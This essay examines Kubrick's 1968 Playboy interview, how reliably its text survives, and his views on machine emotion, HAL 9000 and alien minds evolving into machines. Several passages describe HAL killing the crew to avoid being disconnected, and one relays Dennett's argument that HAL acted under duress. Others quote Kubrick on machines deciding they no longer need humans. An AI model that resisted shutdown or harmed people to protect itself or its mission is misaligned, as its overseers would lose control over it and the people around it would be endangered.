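# Stanley Kubrick's 1968 Playboy Interview on Machine Intelligence and Emotion

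## The interview, its setting and its text

In September 1968, *Playboy* published a long interview with the film director Stanley Kubrick, whose science-fiction film *2001: A Space Odyssey* had opened five months earlier. The journalist Eric Norden asked the questions. Kubrick speculated about God, life on other planets, death and what the year 2001 might be like. He also spoke briefly about machines that might one day outgrow the people who built them.

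In *Stanley Kubrick's Interviews*, Hunt and Ulivieri list fourteen articles, interviews and broadcasts in which Kubrick discussed this film between March 1968 and January 1969, and it is easy to attribute a remark to the wrong one. Besides Norden's (the Playboy interview), two interviews matter most for Kubrick's views on computers. William Kloman's appeared in *The New York Times* on 14 April 1968 (the Kloman interview). Joseph Gelmis's appeared in his 1970 book *The Film Director as Superstar* (the Gelmis interview). According to the text on Archivio Kubrick, a website about the director, it grew out of meetings in 1968 and letters that continued through 1969. Kubrick's best-known remarks on computer emotion come from the Gelmis interview, not from *Playboy*.

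### The film and its makers

*2001* opens among prehistoric ape-men, who wake to find a smooth black slab, the monolith. Soon afterwards one of them picks up a bone and learns to kill with it. The story then jumps to an age of routine travel to the Moon, where scientists have dug up a second monolith that someone buried four million years ago. When sunlight reaches it, it sends a radio signal towards Jupiter. Eighteen months later the spacecraft Discovery is on its way to Jupiter with two astronauts awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, three more in hibernation, and HAL 9000 (HAL), a talking computer that runs the ship. HAL reports a fault in a part of the antenna. The astronauts can find nothing wrong with the part and agree, out of HAL's hearing, to disconnect the computer if it has made a mistake, but HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole on a spacewalk, shuts off life support to the three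 sleepers and refuses to let Bowman back on board. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and pulls out HAL's memory units one by one, while HAL pleads with him and says that it is afraid. Near Jupiter, Bowman finds another monolith, travels through a tunnel of coloured light and ends up in an elegant bedroom, where he ages and lies dying. A last monolith appears at the foot of the bed, and Bowman becomes the Star Child, a glowing foetus that floats in space beside the Earth. No alien appears on screen, and nobody explains what the monoliths are for.

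Kubrick had turned forty that summer. He was a doctor's son from the Bronx who left high school with marks too low for any American college, became a photographer at *Look* magazine at seventeen, and taught himself film-making and most of what he knew about everything else. These details come from Jeremy Bernstein's 1966 *New Yorker* profile, reprinted on the website Scraps from the Loft. By 1968 he had made *Paths of Glory*, *Spartacus*, *Lolita* and the nuclear-war comedy *Dr. Strangelove*. For *2001* he went to Arthur C. Clarke, a British science-fiction writer who lived in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. According to Mikulec's *'2001: A Space Odyssey'*, the two met in New York in April 1964, chose Clarke's short story "The Sentinel" as their starting point, and spent two years turning it into a novel and a screenplay at the same time. The novel is much clearer than the film, which Kubrick wanted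 to be cryptic.

### The magazine and the interviewer

The Playboy Interview was well established by 1968. The series began in September 1962 with the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis, and over the next few years its subjects included Malcolm X, Vladimir Nabokov, Jean-Paul Sartre and Martin Luther King. The interviews nearly always had one subject and printed the questions and answers in full, with no fixed limit on length, so people could ramble. The questions appear under the name "Playboy" rather than the interviewer's, so it is hard to tell how much of them the interviewer wrote and how much the magazine's editors did.

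Little is known about Norden. SF Encyclopedia's *Norden, Eric* describes him as an American journalist and author but gives no dates of birth or death. He also wrote science fiction, including a time-travel story about Hitler, published in the magazine *Cavalier* in January 1968, eight months before the Kubrick interview, and a 1973 novel set in a Nazi-ruled New York. This background may partly explain why he asked Kubrick about beings of pure energy and asked so few questions about film-making. He went on to interview Gore Vidal and Stephen King for *Playboy*, and the magazine's introduction to its 1969 interview with the media theorist Marshall McLuhan also names him as the interviewer, spelling Norden with one r.

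The correct spelling is "Norden", and "Nordern" seems to come from a single book, *Stanley Kubrick: Interviews* (Phillips, 2001), the standard collection. The book's library record lists "Eric Nordern" in the contents, and websites that quote from the book have copied the spelling, including The Marginalian in *Stanley Kubrick on Fear, Mortality, and the Purpose of Life* (2012).

### What Kubrick would not explain

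Science Friday's *50 Years Ago* (2018) reports that hundreds of people walked out of the film's premiere on 3 April 1968 and that the first reviews were harsh. Norden told Kubrick that four New York critics, Renata Adler, John Simon, Judith Crist and Andrew Sarris, had all found the film dull, pretentious and too long, and asked how he accounted for their hostility. In the partial text that Pulse's *Stanley Kubrick interview with Playboy magazine, 1968* provides, Kubrick called New York "the only really hostile city", said reviews elsewhere were ninety-five percent enthusiastic (he cited no source for the figure), and suggested that some of the city's literary people were too materialist and Earth-bound to enjoy a film about cosmic intelligence. He added that the cinemas were full and that the film was on its way to becoming the biggest earner in the history of MGM, the studio behind it.

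*2001* was a hit when Norden interviewed Kubrick, but many viewers did not understand it, and Norden opened by asking what its metaphysical message was. Kubrick declined to put it into words. He said the film was "a nonverbal experience", with less than forty minutes of dialogue in two hours and nineteen minutes, and was meant to work on people as music does. Viewers were free to speculate, but he did not want to "spell out a verbal road map" that everyone would feel obliged to follow.

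Norden tried again, asking for Kubrick's own interpretation. Kubrick cited the *Mona Lisa*, which he called *La Gioconda*, and asked how much anyone would enjoy it today if Leonardo had written on the canvas that the lady "is smiling slightly because she has rotted teeth". He said an explanation from the artist would tie viewers to a reality other than their own. On the third attempt, Norden quoted Clarke, who had said that if anyone understood the film on a first viewing, he and Kubrick had failed. Kubrick disagreed and said Clarke must have been joking.

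Kubrick did not entirely refuse to explain the film. Asked whether *2001* was a religious film, he said that "the God concept" was at its heart, though not the God of any religion on Earth, and later he described an alien calling card left on the Moon as the film's "central situation". But he was generally more willing to speculate about the real world, and he discussed aliens, flying saucers and the intelligence of dolphins at length, citing names and figures. When Norden returned to the film's ideas and asked whether he really thought that humans might be the playthings of higher beings, Kubrick backed away: "I don't really believe anything about them; how can I?" The interview therefore reveals much more about what Kubrick considered possible than about what he meant by any given scene.

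He kept this up for most of his life. According to the text of a 1987 interview on Archivio Kubrick, he opened the conversation by making sure that nobody would ask him "any conceptualizing questions". He made at least one exception, in an interview with Jun'ichi Yaoi that Mikulec quotes. Kubrick said there that he had avoided explaining the ending since the film came out because ideas sound foolish when one just says them. He then explained that godlike beings keep Bowman in a sort of human zoo, study him until he dies, and send him home transformed.

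### What the interview covers

Open Culture's *In 1968, Stanley Kubrick Makes Predictions for 2001* (2014) gives the interview's length as seventeen magazine pages. The transcription at Pulse contains the first eighteen questions and answers, which come to roughly five thousand words, probably about half of the interview.

Those eighteen questions begin with the film's meaning, its critics and its religious content. The conversation then turns to what Kubrick calls a scientific definition of God, which rests on civilizations far older than ours, and to how contact with aliens would affect humanity and whether they would be friendly. Next come life on Mars and the other planets, what astronauts might find on the Moon and, in a digression, dolphins. Two questions on flying saucers follow, then one on whether the speed of light rules out travel between the stars. The transcription stops at the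 end of Kubrick's answer, which closes with frozen astronauts and time dilation.

The rest of the interview turns to life on Earth. The extracts at Open Culture cover freezing the dead (which Kubrick recommended as an investment), the end of old age, holographic television, a machine that could teach a person German in twenty minutes, mind-expanding drugs and the future of sex. They also include a single sentence about a "robot-computer subculture" that might decide it no longer needed man. The later pages also contain the passage that people quote most often outside film circles. Norden asks why a man who has filmed space flight so vividly refuses to board an airliner, and Kubrick replies with several paragraphs on the fear of death and the need to make one's own meaning.

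Computers take up very little of the interview. Neither HAL nor the word "computer" comes up in the first eighteen answers, which come closest with a passing reference to "immortal machine entities" as a stage in the evolution of aliens. The sentence on the robot-computer subculture is fewer than thirty words long. Poirier (1974) quotes an admiring remark by Kubrick about HAL and computers more intelligent than men, but it is uncertain which interview that came from. Even if it came from this one, computers probably take up no more than a few percent of the text. It is a little odd, then, that one of the alternative titles Hunt and Ulivieri record for the interview is "I really think I'm entitled to an answer to that question", a line HAL speaks when Bowman is coming to disconnect it.

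### Where the text survives

*Playboy* published the interview in volume 15, number 9. Jerome Agel reprinted it in *The Making of Kubrick's 2001*, a paperback of documents about the film. Sources date the book to 1970, 1971 or 1972. Cinephilia & Beyond's piece of the same title describes the reprint as complete and says it closes the book. Hunt and Ulivieri also list a reprint in a 1997 Venice Biennale volume, another in the 2001 University Press of Mississippi collection edited by Phillips, and excerpts in Taschen's *The Stanley Kubrick Archives* (2005). The interview fills pages 47 to 74 of the Mississippi book, according to the bibliographic site FantLab.

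The best free source online is the set of magazine page scans in Flashbak's *Stanley Kubrick On Life, Death And God's Ferret Of Fear*. The Pulse text contains errors and ends with a note that the transcription is still "to be completed". In a passage about an astronomer's views on UFOs, for example, Kubrick appears to say "as we wrote in Playboy", where "we" must be a mistake for "he". Mikulec's page has only two exchanges, the ones on flying and on the meaning of life, under the words "the complete 1968 Playboy interview". The Marginalian and Flashbak print the same two, and all three pages have an ellipsis at the same point in the same paragraph. Flashbak credits The Marginalian (under its old name, BrainPickings), so these are probably copies of one excerpt, and their agreement is no evidence that the wording is correct.

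### Edited speech

How closely the printed text matches what Kubrick said in the room matters more than usual, because he took such trouble over what appeared under his name. Vanity Fair's *A Film Odyssey* quotes a directive to the film's publicity team: "He and he alone will say what he thinks."

In the spring of 1968, the newspaper *BOOKS* interviewed Kubrick, who had agreed on condition that he could review and edit the transcript. Archivio Kubrick's *The Territorial Imperative of Stanley Kubrick* reports that the conversation lasted eight hours and that he approved four comments, one of which was "I'd rather not discuss the film." The editors had set aside half of the front page, so they filled it by repeating the sentence "We've just spent eight hours interviewing Stanley Kubrick", with the four comments scattered among the repetitions.

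Bernstein, a physicist who wrote for *The New Yorker*, had a similar experience. He didn't own a tape recorder when he came to write his profile, and Kubrick insisted on using one of his own. When Bernstein later quoted something from the tape that Kubrick did not like, Kubrick replied, according to Scraps from the Loft, "I know it's on the tape, but I will deny saying it anyway." Kubrick also corrected the proofs of the profile.

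Because that tape survives, Kubrick's speech can be compared with the printed profile. *Transcript of Kubrick interview with Jeremy Bernstein 11-27-66* (2017) is full of false starts and "you know". (The date in the title is a year late, since the profile appeared two weeks before it.) Some of the changes are ordinary tidying, such as cutting the "you know" from Kubrick's remark that he "backed into this, you know, fantastically good job". But some of the facts changed as well. On the tape Kubrick says he sold his first short film for about a hundred dollars less than it cost him, which he calls a small loss, while in the profile he sells it for about a hundred dollars more. Kubrick, Bernstein or an editor could have made the change, and the profile gives no sign of it.

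Journalists also cut interviews heavily. When Gelmis interviewed Kubrick again about his next film, *A Clockwork Orange*, the transcript was about 17,000 words long and the published article fewer than 1,400, according to The Sticking Place's *Kubrick Gelmis Interview*.

There is no direct evidence of this kind for the *Playboy* interview. No tape or marked-up transcript is known, nor any account by Norden of what Kubrick struck out. An archive at Wilkes University holds what looks like a proof of the magazine's January 1968 interview with Norman Mailer (Caroll, 1968). *Playboy* may have shown such proofs to its subjects, but the document does not establish that it showed one to Mailer, let alone to Kubrick.

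More tellingly, the answers run in long, finished paragraphs with hardly a hesitation, unlike anything on the Bernstein tape. In one, Kubrick quotes more than fifty consecutive words from a 1960 report to NASA on the effects of discovering alien life. People do not do that from memory in conversation, so somebody worked on the text with the report in hand, possibly Kubrick, Norden or a fact-checker at the magazine. Kubrick seems to have been content with the result, since Hunt and Ulivieri list statements and photo captions of his in the same Agel book that reprinted the interview in full. The opinions can safely be treated as his. Individual phrases, such as "robot-computer subculture", are less certainly his, and an argument that depends on the exact choice of words may be relying on Norden's.

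## What Kubrick said about computers, emotion and HAL

### The remark in Playboy

Only one remark about the future of computers is confirmed as coming from the Playboy interview, and it appears in the extracts at Open Culture. Kubrick supposes "it's not inconceivable" that in the distant future "a semisentient robot-computer subculture could evolve" and might one day decide it no longer needed man.

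Kubrick hedged this prediction heavily. He was talking about the distant future rather than 2001. "Not inconceivable" means only that he could imagine it, and "I suppose" weakens even that. The machines are only half sentient, they "could" evolve, and they "might" come to a decision. An editor may have supplied a word or two of this, but Kubrick sounded certain elsewhere in the interview. He was "sure" that there would be holographic television, and he believed that freezing the dead would be a major industry within ten years. He also didn't say whether the machines, after making their decision, would ignore people, leave them or kill them.

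Open Culture prints the sentence without the question before it, so it is unclear whether Norden had asked about HAL. Neither its extracts nor Flashbak's mention HAL or feelings in machines, and no statement by Kubrick on either subject is confirmed as coming from the *Playboy* interview.

In the text at Pulse, Kubrick talks to Norden about what humans owe to dolphins as intelligent beings of another kind, but he does not extend the point to computers. He is disturbed by reports, officially denied, that the US Navy was strapping live torpedoes to dolphins, and he takes them as a sign of how people might treat intelligent races on other planets. He contrasts this with a Soviet ban on catching dolphins, which rested on the view that killing one was morally equivalent to murder.

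### The "sacrosanct" passage

In a passage that Poirier (1974) quotes, Kubrick asks at what point machine intelligence "deserves the same consideration as biological intelligence". He says that once a computer learns by experience as well as from its programming, and has more information than any number of human geniuses, people no longer understand it or know what it is thinking about. They might then ask in what way it is "any less sacrosanct than biological intelligence", and the answer might not flatter biological intelligence.

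Poirier names no source for the passage, saying only that someone had prompted Kubrick to talk about the affection that *2001* induces for HAL. It is not in the Kloman interview, in Kubrick's answers about HAL in the Gelmis interview, or in the first half of the *Playboy* interview. It could come from later in the *Playboy* interview, from Kubrick's own statements in Agel's book, or from Alexander Walker's *Stanley Kubrick Directs*, which Hunt and Ulivieri date to 1970–1971.

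The only clue, a faint one, is a mailing-list message in which Burch (1997) mentions a *Wired* article about Kubrick's planned film on artificial intelligence. The article quoted remarks Kubrick made in 1971. If the passage was among them, Walker's book would be the obvious place to look. But Agel's reprint of the Playboy interview may also date from 1971, so even a firm date would not settle whether the passage comes from the interview. Until someone finds it in the magazine, it should not be cited as part of the Playboy interview.

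### HAL in the Kloman and Gelmis interviews

Kubrick's firmly sourced statements about HAL's emotions come from two other interviews. The earlier one, *In 2001, Will Love Be a Seven-letter Word?*, dates from April 1968, less than two weeks after the premiere. The interviewer, Kloman, asked whether men were becoming more like computers as computers became more like men. Kubrick said they were not, "unfortunately", since people were no more rational than they had ever been. He said HAL was programmed with emotions because most advanced computer technologists felt that once computers were more intelligent than men, emotions "may be a part of their equipment". He added that emotions might be "a useful short-cut to forming attitudes".

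Kubrick described machines as man's "children" and said they were beginning to attract affection and obsession. His examples were a Nikon camera, an Italian sports car and a tape recorder, so he was talking about people's feelings for machines, not machines' own feelings.

He went further in his interview with Gelmis, published in 1970 in *The Film Director as Superstar*. Gelmis asked why the computer was more emotional than the human beings. Kubrick replied that HAL was the central character of that part of the film, and that he had wanted people to think about sharing a planet with "machine entities" (a phrase he applied to aliens in *Playboy*) that had the emotional potential of humans and were at least as intelligent. HAL had suffered "an acute emotional crisis" because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible. He said most advanced computer theorists believed it "inevitable"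 that a computer more intelligent than man and able to learn by experience would develop an equivalent range of reactions, such as fear, love, hate and envy. Such a computer could become as incomprehensible as a human being and have a nervous breakdown.

These statements do not quite agree. Kubrick told Kloman that emotions "may" be part of an intelligent computer and that HAL's were programmed in, but he told Gelmis that they would inevitably develop. Bowman gives a third explanation in the film, which *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020) quotes. He tells a television interviewer that HAL "acts like he has genuine emotions" because its makers programmed it that way to make it easier to talk to, and that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real. Kubrick's timing also varies. In *Playboy* he places the semisentient machines in the distant future, while in the Gelmis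 interview he says the world "soon will be" full of machines with the full human emotional range.

### The argument put together

Combined, the remarks make up something like an argument, though Kubrick never set it out in one place.

| Claim | Where Kubrick makes it |
|---|---|
| A computer learns from experience | Poirier's passage; Gelmis |
| It comes to exceed human intelligence | Poirier's passage; Kloman; Gelmis |
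| People no longer understand it | Poirier's passage; Gelmis |
| It has emotions | Kloman ("may"); Gelmis ("inevitable") |
| It can break down | Gelmis |
| It may deserve the same consideration as a living mind | Poirier's passage |
| Such machines might decide they no longer need humans | *Playboy* |

A machine that learns could still level off before it surpasses human intelligence, but Kubrick assumes without argument that it won't. The claim that people will stop understanding the machine is better supported, because if its behaviour depends on its experience as well as its program, knowing the program is not enough to predict what it will do.

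A machine can surprise its makers with very little learning. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. In a 1997 essay on HAL, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes how it took a stray pawn while Kasparov was attacking its king. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, would never have dared to consider the move. But Kasparov's team could see the purpose of Deep Blue's winning attack afterwards, so its play was less opaque than what Kubrick had in mind.

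The earlier steps of Kubrick's argument don't show that a machine would have emotions. His only support for that claim is what the experts believe. If the machine does have emotions, a breakdown follows fairly easily, because whatever can shift its priorities can also shift them wrongly. But a machine can also malfunction without emotions, so a malfunction wouldn't prove that it had them.

The claim that machines have moral standing needs a separate premise about what entitles a being to moral consideration. In the passage that Poirier quotes, Kubrick appeals only to intelligence and does not mention feeling. He asks what makes biological intelligence special, and "the capacity to suffer" is a sufficient answer. In *Playboy*, the machine subculture could make its decision without emotion or moral standing, as long as it could manage without people.

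### The experts

Kubrick's claim about machine emotions rests on expert opinion. He also described what experts thought in an interview with Charlie Kohler for the magazine *Eye*, conducted a few days after the film opened and published in August 1968. He said that space stations and lunar bases were well agreed upon and that the only real question was "the concept of the ultra-intelligent machine", on which he had found "a prevailing consensus among the computer experts". He did not say that the experts agreed about emotions.

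The mathematician I. J. Good had used the term "ultraintelligent machine" in the title of a 1965 paper. According to Gizmodo, he defined it as a machine that far surpasses human beings in all intellectual activities. Good was also one of twenty-one scientists and other thinkers interviewed in 1966 for a prologue to the film. According to *2001 The Secrets of Kubrick's Classic* (Barnes, 2005), some of them spoke of ultra-intelligent computers that could have personality traits. Almost forty years later, Good stood by the idea that computers could have such traits, joking that his Windows 98 computer told lies and often forced him to shut it down improperly, which in a human "would be called neurotic".

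So at least one serious mathematician had told the film-makers something close to what Kubrick later told Gelmis, but that doesn't show that "most" theorists agreed. The prologue was mainly about life on other worlds, and Scraps from the Loft lists its experts' fields as space, theology, chemistry, biology and astronomy. Kubrick cut the prologue after the first screening for MGM's executives.

Kubrick's best-known adviser on computers was Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT. David Stork, who edited *HAL's Legacy*, a book of essays on the film's computer, writes that only Kubrick and Clarke had more influence on the film's vision of computing. Minsky gives a more modest account in *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, recorded for Web of Stories in 2011. He says Kubrick first came to see him about computer graphics, then invited him to the studio and talked with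 him at length without telling him the story. Minsky remembered Kubrick asking whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. He answered that their voices would be very good, but he doubted they would understand what they were saying very well. In another Web of Stories clip, he says he knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine in it.

The advice Minsky recalled was more cautious than the consensus Kubrick described, and it was about speech and understanding rather than feelings. He wasn't hostile to the idea of machine emotion, though, and later wrote a book called *The Emotion Machine*. He was recalling the advice some forty-five years after the event, when he knew how his forecast had turned out, so he may have remembered it as neater than it was.

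Kubrick may also have been choosing advisers who were likely to agree with him. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’* reproduces a memo of 22 September 1965 to his colleague Roger Caras. In it, Kubrick asked for a "mad computer expert" to help with dialogue and jargon, and he wanted somebody with an eye on the future of computers, not a "stick-in-the-mud". By 31 August 1966 he was calling "a psychotic computer" one of the story's main themes and asking Caras whether IBM knew about it. He may have meant bold theorists when he later cited the "advanced" ones.

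### Why HAL breaks down

When Kohler asked why HAL rebelled, Kubrick said he did not like to interpret the story. He changed the subject to the coincidence that each letter of HAL comes just before the corresponding letter of IBM in the alphabet. He gave Gelmis the answer about fallibility. Clarke's novel gives another explanation, which Dennett quotes at length. HAL knows the real purpose of the voyage and has orders to hide it from Bowman and Poole, and the conflict between "truth, and concealment of truth" slowly destroys its integrity. HAL begins to make mistakes but, like a neurotic who cannot observe his own symptoms, would have denied it.

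The novel cannot settle what happens in the film. Kubrick told Gelmis that Clarke wrote it from the existing script material and an impression of some of the footage, before seeing the finished film. Still, the two explanations are compatible, and both involve a machine that cannot admit to being wrong. Kubrick's explanation starts only after HAL has made a mistake about the antenna, and he gives no reason for that mistake, which Clarke's conflicting orders could explain. There is a hint of those orders in the film too, when HAL tells Bowman of a suspicion that there are "some extremely odd things about this mission" just before reporting the fault.

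Dennett sees a different weakness in the story's claim that HAL is both heuristic and incapable of error. A heuristic program saves time by cutting its searches short, so it must sometimes miss the right answer. Alan Turing made a similar point in 1946, when he wrote that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent. On this view, HAL's mistake is unsurprising. The problem is that everyone, including HAL, believes HAL cannot make one, which is close to Kubrick's own diagnosis.

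HAL may have killed without having a breakdown. Dennett suggests that a lawyer for HAL could plead duress. HAL has learned that the astronauts may disconnect it, does not know that the process is reversible, and may believe that the mission will fail without it. A machine that felt nothing could make the same decision based on a goal and a few beliefs. Even within the story, the killings are therefore weaker evidence of emotion than they seem, and the main evidence is that HAL says "I'm afraid" at the end.

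### From intelligence to emotion

Whether intelligent machines would have emotions depends on what an emotion is. Fear can mean a control state that seizes attention, puts some goals ahead of others and then fades, or it can mean the unpleasant feeling of being afraid. Dennett describes how a computer might have the control state, using variables that affect dozens of processes at once and fade on a schedule. Kubrick's "equivalent range of emotional reactions" could refer to either control states or feelings.

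The best argument for control states is that an agent in the real world does not have time to think everything through before it acts, so it needs a quick way to tell what matters. Dennett cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's experiments with brain-damaged people, whose lack of emotional disturbance severely impairs their practical decisions. Kubrick expressed much the same idea when he spoke to Kloman about a short-cut to forming attitudes, and it is the best reason he gave for machine emotion in any of these interviews.

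Deep Blue is a counterexample, since it won a chess game against the world champion without anything resembling emotion. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan said of it, "The machine has no fear." Dennett replies that chess is a small, closed world in which a fast enough machine can rely on calculation. That seems right, but it supports only a weaker claim than Kubrick's. A machine that has to act quickly in an open world probably needs something that serves the same function as emotions, but not necessarily love, hate or envy. People have those because of how they evolved as social animals, and a machine would have to get them from its designers or learn them from human examples.

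The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the finest emotions would come late, and calls mastering them "the last frontier" in *Spielberg catches Kubrick’s baton*, his review of the film Steven Spielberg made from Kubrick's *A.I.* project. Kubrick seems to have kept to his own view. In another mailing-list message, Finney (2001) passes on a statement by Sara Maitland, who worked with Kubrick on *A.I.*, that he believed computers would become truly intelligent, "including emotionally". This is third-hand, as Finney took it from a website citing her article.

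Whether a machine could feel emotion is harder to argue about. If a state in a machine did everything that fear does in a person, including causing the same disorders, it would be difficult to say what was missing apart from the biology. But people can build or train a machine to talk about fear whether or not it feels any, as Bowman suspects of HAL. Dennett thinks that HAL has "something very much like emotions", but asks "who's to say?" about whether to call them real.

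The objection is more pressing for language models, because they learn from human writing and would pick up the vocabulary of fear whether or not they felt any. Moller's *When the Machine Says “I’m Afraid”* describes an experiment in which researchers altered certain internal features of a language model. Amplifying the features made the model claim less often that it had experiences, and suppressing them made it claim this more often. The researchers warned that this was not direct evidence of consciousness. But it suggests that a model's statements about its inner life depend on settings an engineer can adjust, which makes them poor evidence of whether it has one.

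On moral standing, Moller similarly argues that a model's denial that it is conscious may be as much a product of training as a claim that it is. If only beings that can feel are owed consideration, settling whether a machine is owed any requires better evidence than its own statements. Dennett's position gives a quicker answer in one case, since he holds that an artificial being with exactly the capabilities and dispositions of a real person would deserve the same moral standing as that person.

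## Alien minds and the future of the human species

Kubrick told Norden that alien minds much older than ours might have become machines, and later something even stranger.

### The argument from the number of stars

In the interview text at Pulse, Kubrick estimated that our galaxy has about 100 billion stars and the visible universe about 100 billion galaxies, which makes about 10²² stars. He thought it "fairly certain" that life would emerge on a planet in a stable orbit that was neither too hot nor too cold, given a few billion years of chance chemistry. He said the odds were high that some of this life would become intelligent. Since the Sun is not an old star, much of that life would have started earlier than ours. He concluded that there are probably billions of planets whose inhabitants are hundreds of thousands of years ahead of us.

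Kubrick had been making this case since at least January 1966, when Hollis Alpert profiled him in *The New York Times*. In that article, which Mikulec reprints, Kubrick attributes the idea to statistics from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which he says estimated that our galaxy has 640,000 Earth-like planets. Stephen Dole's 1964 study for RAND, the likely source, put the number at around 600 million, so the 640,000 figure seems to be missing three zeros.

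Even an error that size hardly matters here, because nobody knows how often life and intelligence arise. The expected number of advanced civilizations is the number of stars multiplied by the chance that a given star has one, and the result depends almost entirely on that chance.

| Chance per star | Expected in our galaxy | Expected in the visible universe |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | 100,000 | 10¹⁶ |
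| 10⁻¹³ | 0.01 | 1 billion |
| 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹¹ | 1 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |

For there to be billions of planets with intelligent life, as Kubrick supposes, the chance of it arising must be at least 10⁻¹³, or one in ten trillion. Nothing he cites shows that the chance is that high. If life needs a sufficiently unlikely run of chemical accidents to get started, the chance could be 10⁻³⁰, and we would almost certainly be alone. Our own existence doesn't settle the question, because anyone who asks it must live on a planet where intelligence arose, however rare such planets are. Life does seem to have appeared fairly early in Earth's history, which is some evidence that it starts easily, but a species that could build a radio took billions of years longer to evolve.

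Even if Kubrick was right about there being billions of advanced civilizations, they might be very far away. A chance of 10⁻¹³ means one for every hundred galaxies, and the nearest would probably be tens of millions of light years from Earth.

The claim that other minds would be superior to ours is stronger, if such minds exist and their civilizations last. Suppose civilizations had appeared at a steady rate for five billion years and none had died out. Only about two in a million would be less than ten thousand years old, and nearly all the others would be far older than ours. But if civilizations usually destroy themselves within a few thousand years, hardly any would be much more advanced than we are.

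Astronomers have since confirmed part of the argument. In 1968 they knew of no planets around other stars. By 2026 they had confirmed more than six thousand, and their surveys suggest that most stars have at least one. But nobody has confirmed life on any of these planets, and nobody yet knows how likely life is to begin and become intelligent.

Kubrick also thought there was direct evidence of alien intelligence. He told Kloman in April 1968 that pulsars, newly discovered sources of regular radio pulses, pointed to "highly advanced civilizations". Astronomers soon worked out that pulsars were spinning neutron stars, the dense remnants of dead stars. Kubrick had added that the odds favoured alien intelligence even without the pulsars, so this mistake barely weakened his main argument.

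Kubrick relied heavily on scientific authorities, but experts who called something possible impressed him much more than those who called it impossible. He cited the plant physiologist Frank Salisbury, who suggested that flashes on Mars could be nuclear explosions, and the Soviet astronomer Josef Shklovsky, who thought the planet's two moons were hollow satellites built by Martians. Kubrick enjoyed the idea but judged that the evidence was against it. (Spacecraft photographs have since shown that the moons are cratered rock.) He was less careful about UFOs. He cited a French general and the astronomer J. Allen Hynek in favour of a serious investigation, said the evidence "proves they're up there", and dismissed the official study then under way at the University of Colorado. When scientists said that nothing could travel faster than light, he replied that eminent men had once scoffed at meteorites.

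According to Barnes, the experts Kubrick interviewed on camera for the film's abandoned prologue all thought intelligent life elsewhere was likely. But the prologue was hardly a neutral survey, since Kubrick's assistant Tony Frewin said it was meant to show audiences that the question was scientifically respectable.

### From flesh to machine to energy

Kubrick told Norden that older life forms may have progressed from biological species, "fragile shells for the mind at best", to "immortal machine entities". Over countless eons, they could then become beings of pure energy and spirit, with limitless potential and intelligence beyond human understanding. He had given Kloman a version with one more step, in which creatures that had overcome death became part animal and part machine before becoming all machine. He said this was "generally thought" but did not say who thought it.

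Kubrick returned to the idea in an interview with Jun'ichi Yaoi, which The Forward's *Stanley Kubrick Explains The Ending Of ‘2001’ (Kind Of)* dates to 1980. In it he described the film's aliens as "creatures of pure energy", according to World of Reel's *Stanley Kubrick Explains Enigmatic ‘2001’ Ending For The First Time* (2018). In 1993 Frewin telephoned the roboticist Hans Moravec to say that Kubrick had greatly appreciated *Mind Children*, Moravec's 1988 book about machines as humanity's successors. In *Stanley Kubrick's A.I. film and my Mind Children book* (2001), Moravec suggests that Kubrick liked the book because it expressed ideas he had "settled on decades before", and cites the Kloman interview as evidence. This is Moravec's inference, since the two men never spoke directly.

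The step from flesh to machine has some support. People already live with pacemakers and cochlear implants, and computers now do a great deal of intellectual work that only humans could do in 1968. But neither shows that a mind can move from a brain into a machine. When Kubrick calls the body a shell, he assumes that the mind could do without it. His sequence could describe either immortality or extinction. The species might survive if a mind is a pattern of activity that other hardware could run. If the mind depends on living tissue, the species would die out and leave machines behind, perhaps something like the robot-computer subculture that no longer needed man.

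"Immortal" is also too strong. Repairs and backup copies might protect a machine from ageing, but it could still have an accident or run out of power.

The last step has no comparable support. In physics, energy is a quantity that matter and fields have, not a material for making a body. Light can carry information, but a mind also needs parts that store information and act on one another, and Kubrick doesn't explain what would do this once matter was gone. "Spirit" isn't a physical term. When Kloman remarked that the idea seemed very Platonic, Kubrick agreed.

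### A scientific definition of God

Kubrick did not believe in any of Earth's monotheistic religions, but he thought that these beings would fit "an intriguing scientific definition of God". They would be gods to less advanced races, he said, just as a man would seem a god to an ant that somehow understood that men existed. They might communicate by telepathy throughout the cosmos, read every intelligent mind as easily as we switch on the radio, control matter and energy completely, and finally merge into one immortal consciousness. That would make them omniscient and omnipotent. (According to Barnes, I. J. Good had suggested telepathy as a next stage of human evolution in his interview for the prologue.)

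This definition leaves out much of what believers usually mean by God. Kubrick's beings evolved inside the universe, so they did not create it, and the definition does not require them to be good. When Norden asked whether there could be minds as far above them as they are above us, Kubrick said, "Of course there could be", so they may be neither supreme nor truly omnipotent.

Their omniscience also conflicts with known physics. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, so beings spread across the cosmos could not know everything as it happened. Kubrick saw the difficulty and suggested that the speed of light might not limit them. He mentioned theoretical work on the possibility of exceeding it by Gerald Feinberg, a physicist at Columbia University, but nobody has since found anything that travels faster than light.

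These objections do not refute the more modest claim that humans could not tell a sufficiently advanced mind from a god, which requires neither telepathy nor bodies of pure energy. Kubrick had told Kloman something similar when he cited Clarke's belief that technology fifty thousand years ahead of ours would seem like magic.

### The ant and the motive for conquest

When Norden asked why such beings would take any interest in man, Kubrick said they might not, and that their motives would be "as alien to us as their intelligence". He still reasoned about their motives when Norden later asked why he assumed that extraterrestrials would be benevolent. Kubrick said he doubted that he would rush to crush an ant that traced "I am sentient; let's talk things over" in the sand at his feet.

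The image of an ant that writes in English is appealing, and it shows that great superiority need not produce cruelty. But real ants can't write, and people destroy their nests when laying foundations, usually without ill will and without checking whether the ants are trying to communicate. Kubrick allowed for this when he predicted "benevolence, or at least indifference", but indifference from something powerful can be deadly. In the passage on death at Flashbak, he himself says the most terrifying fact about the universe is that it is indifferent.

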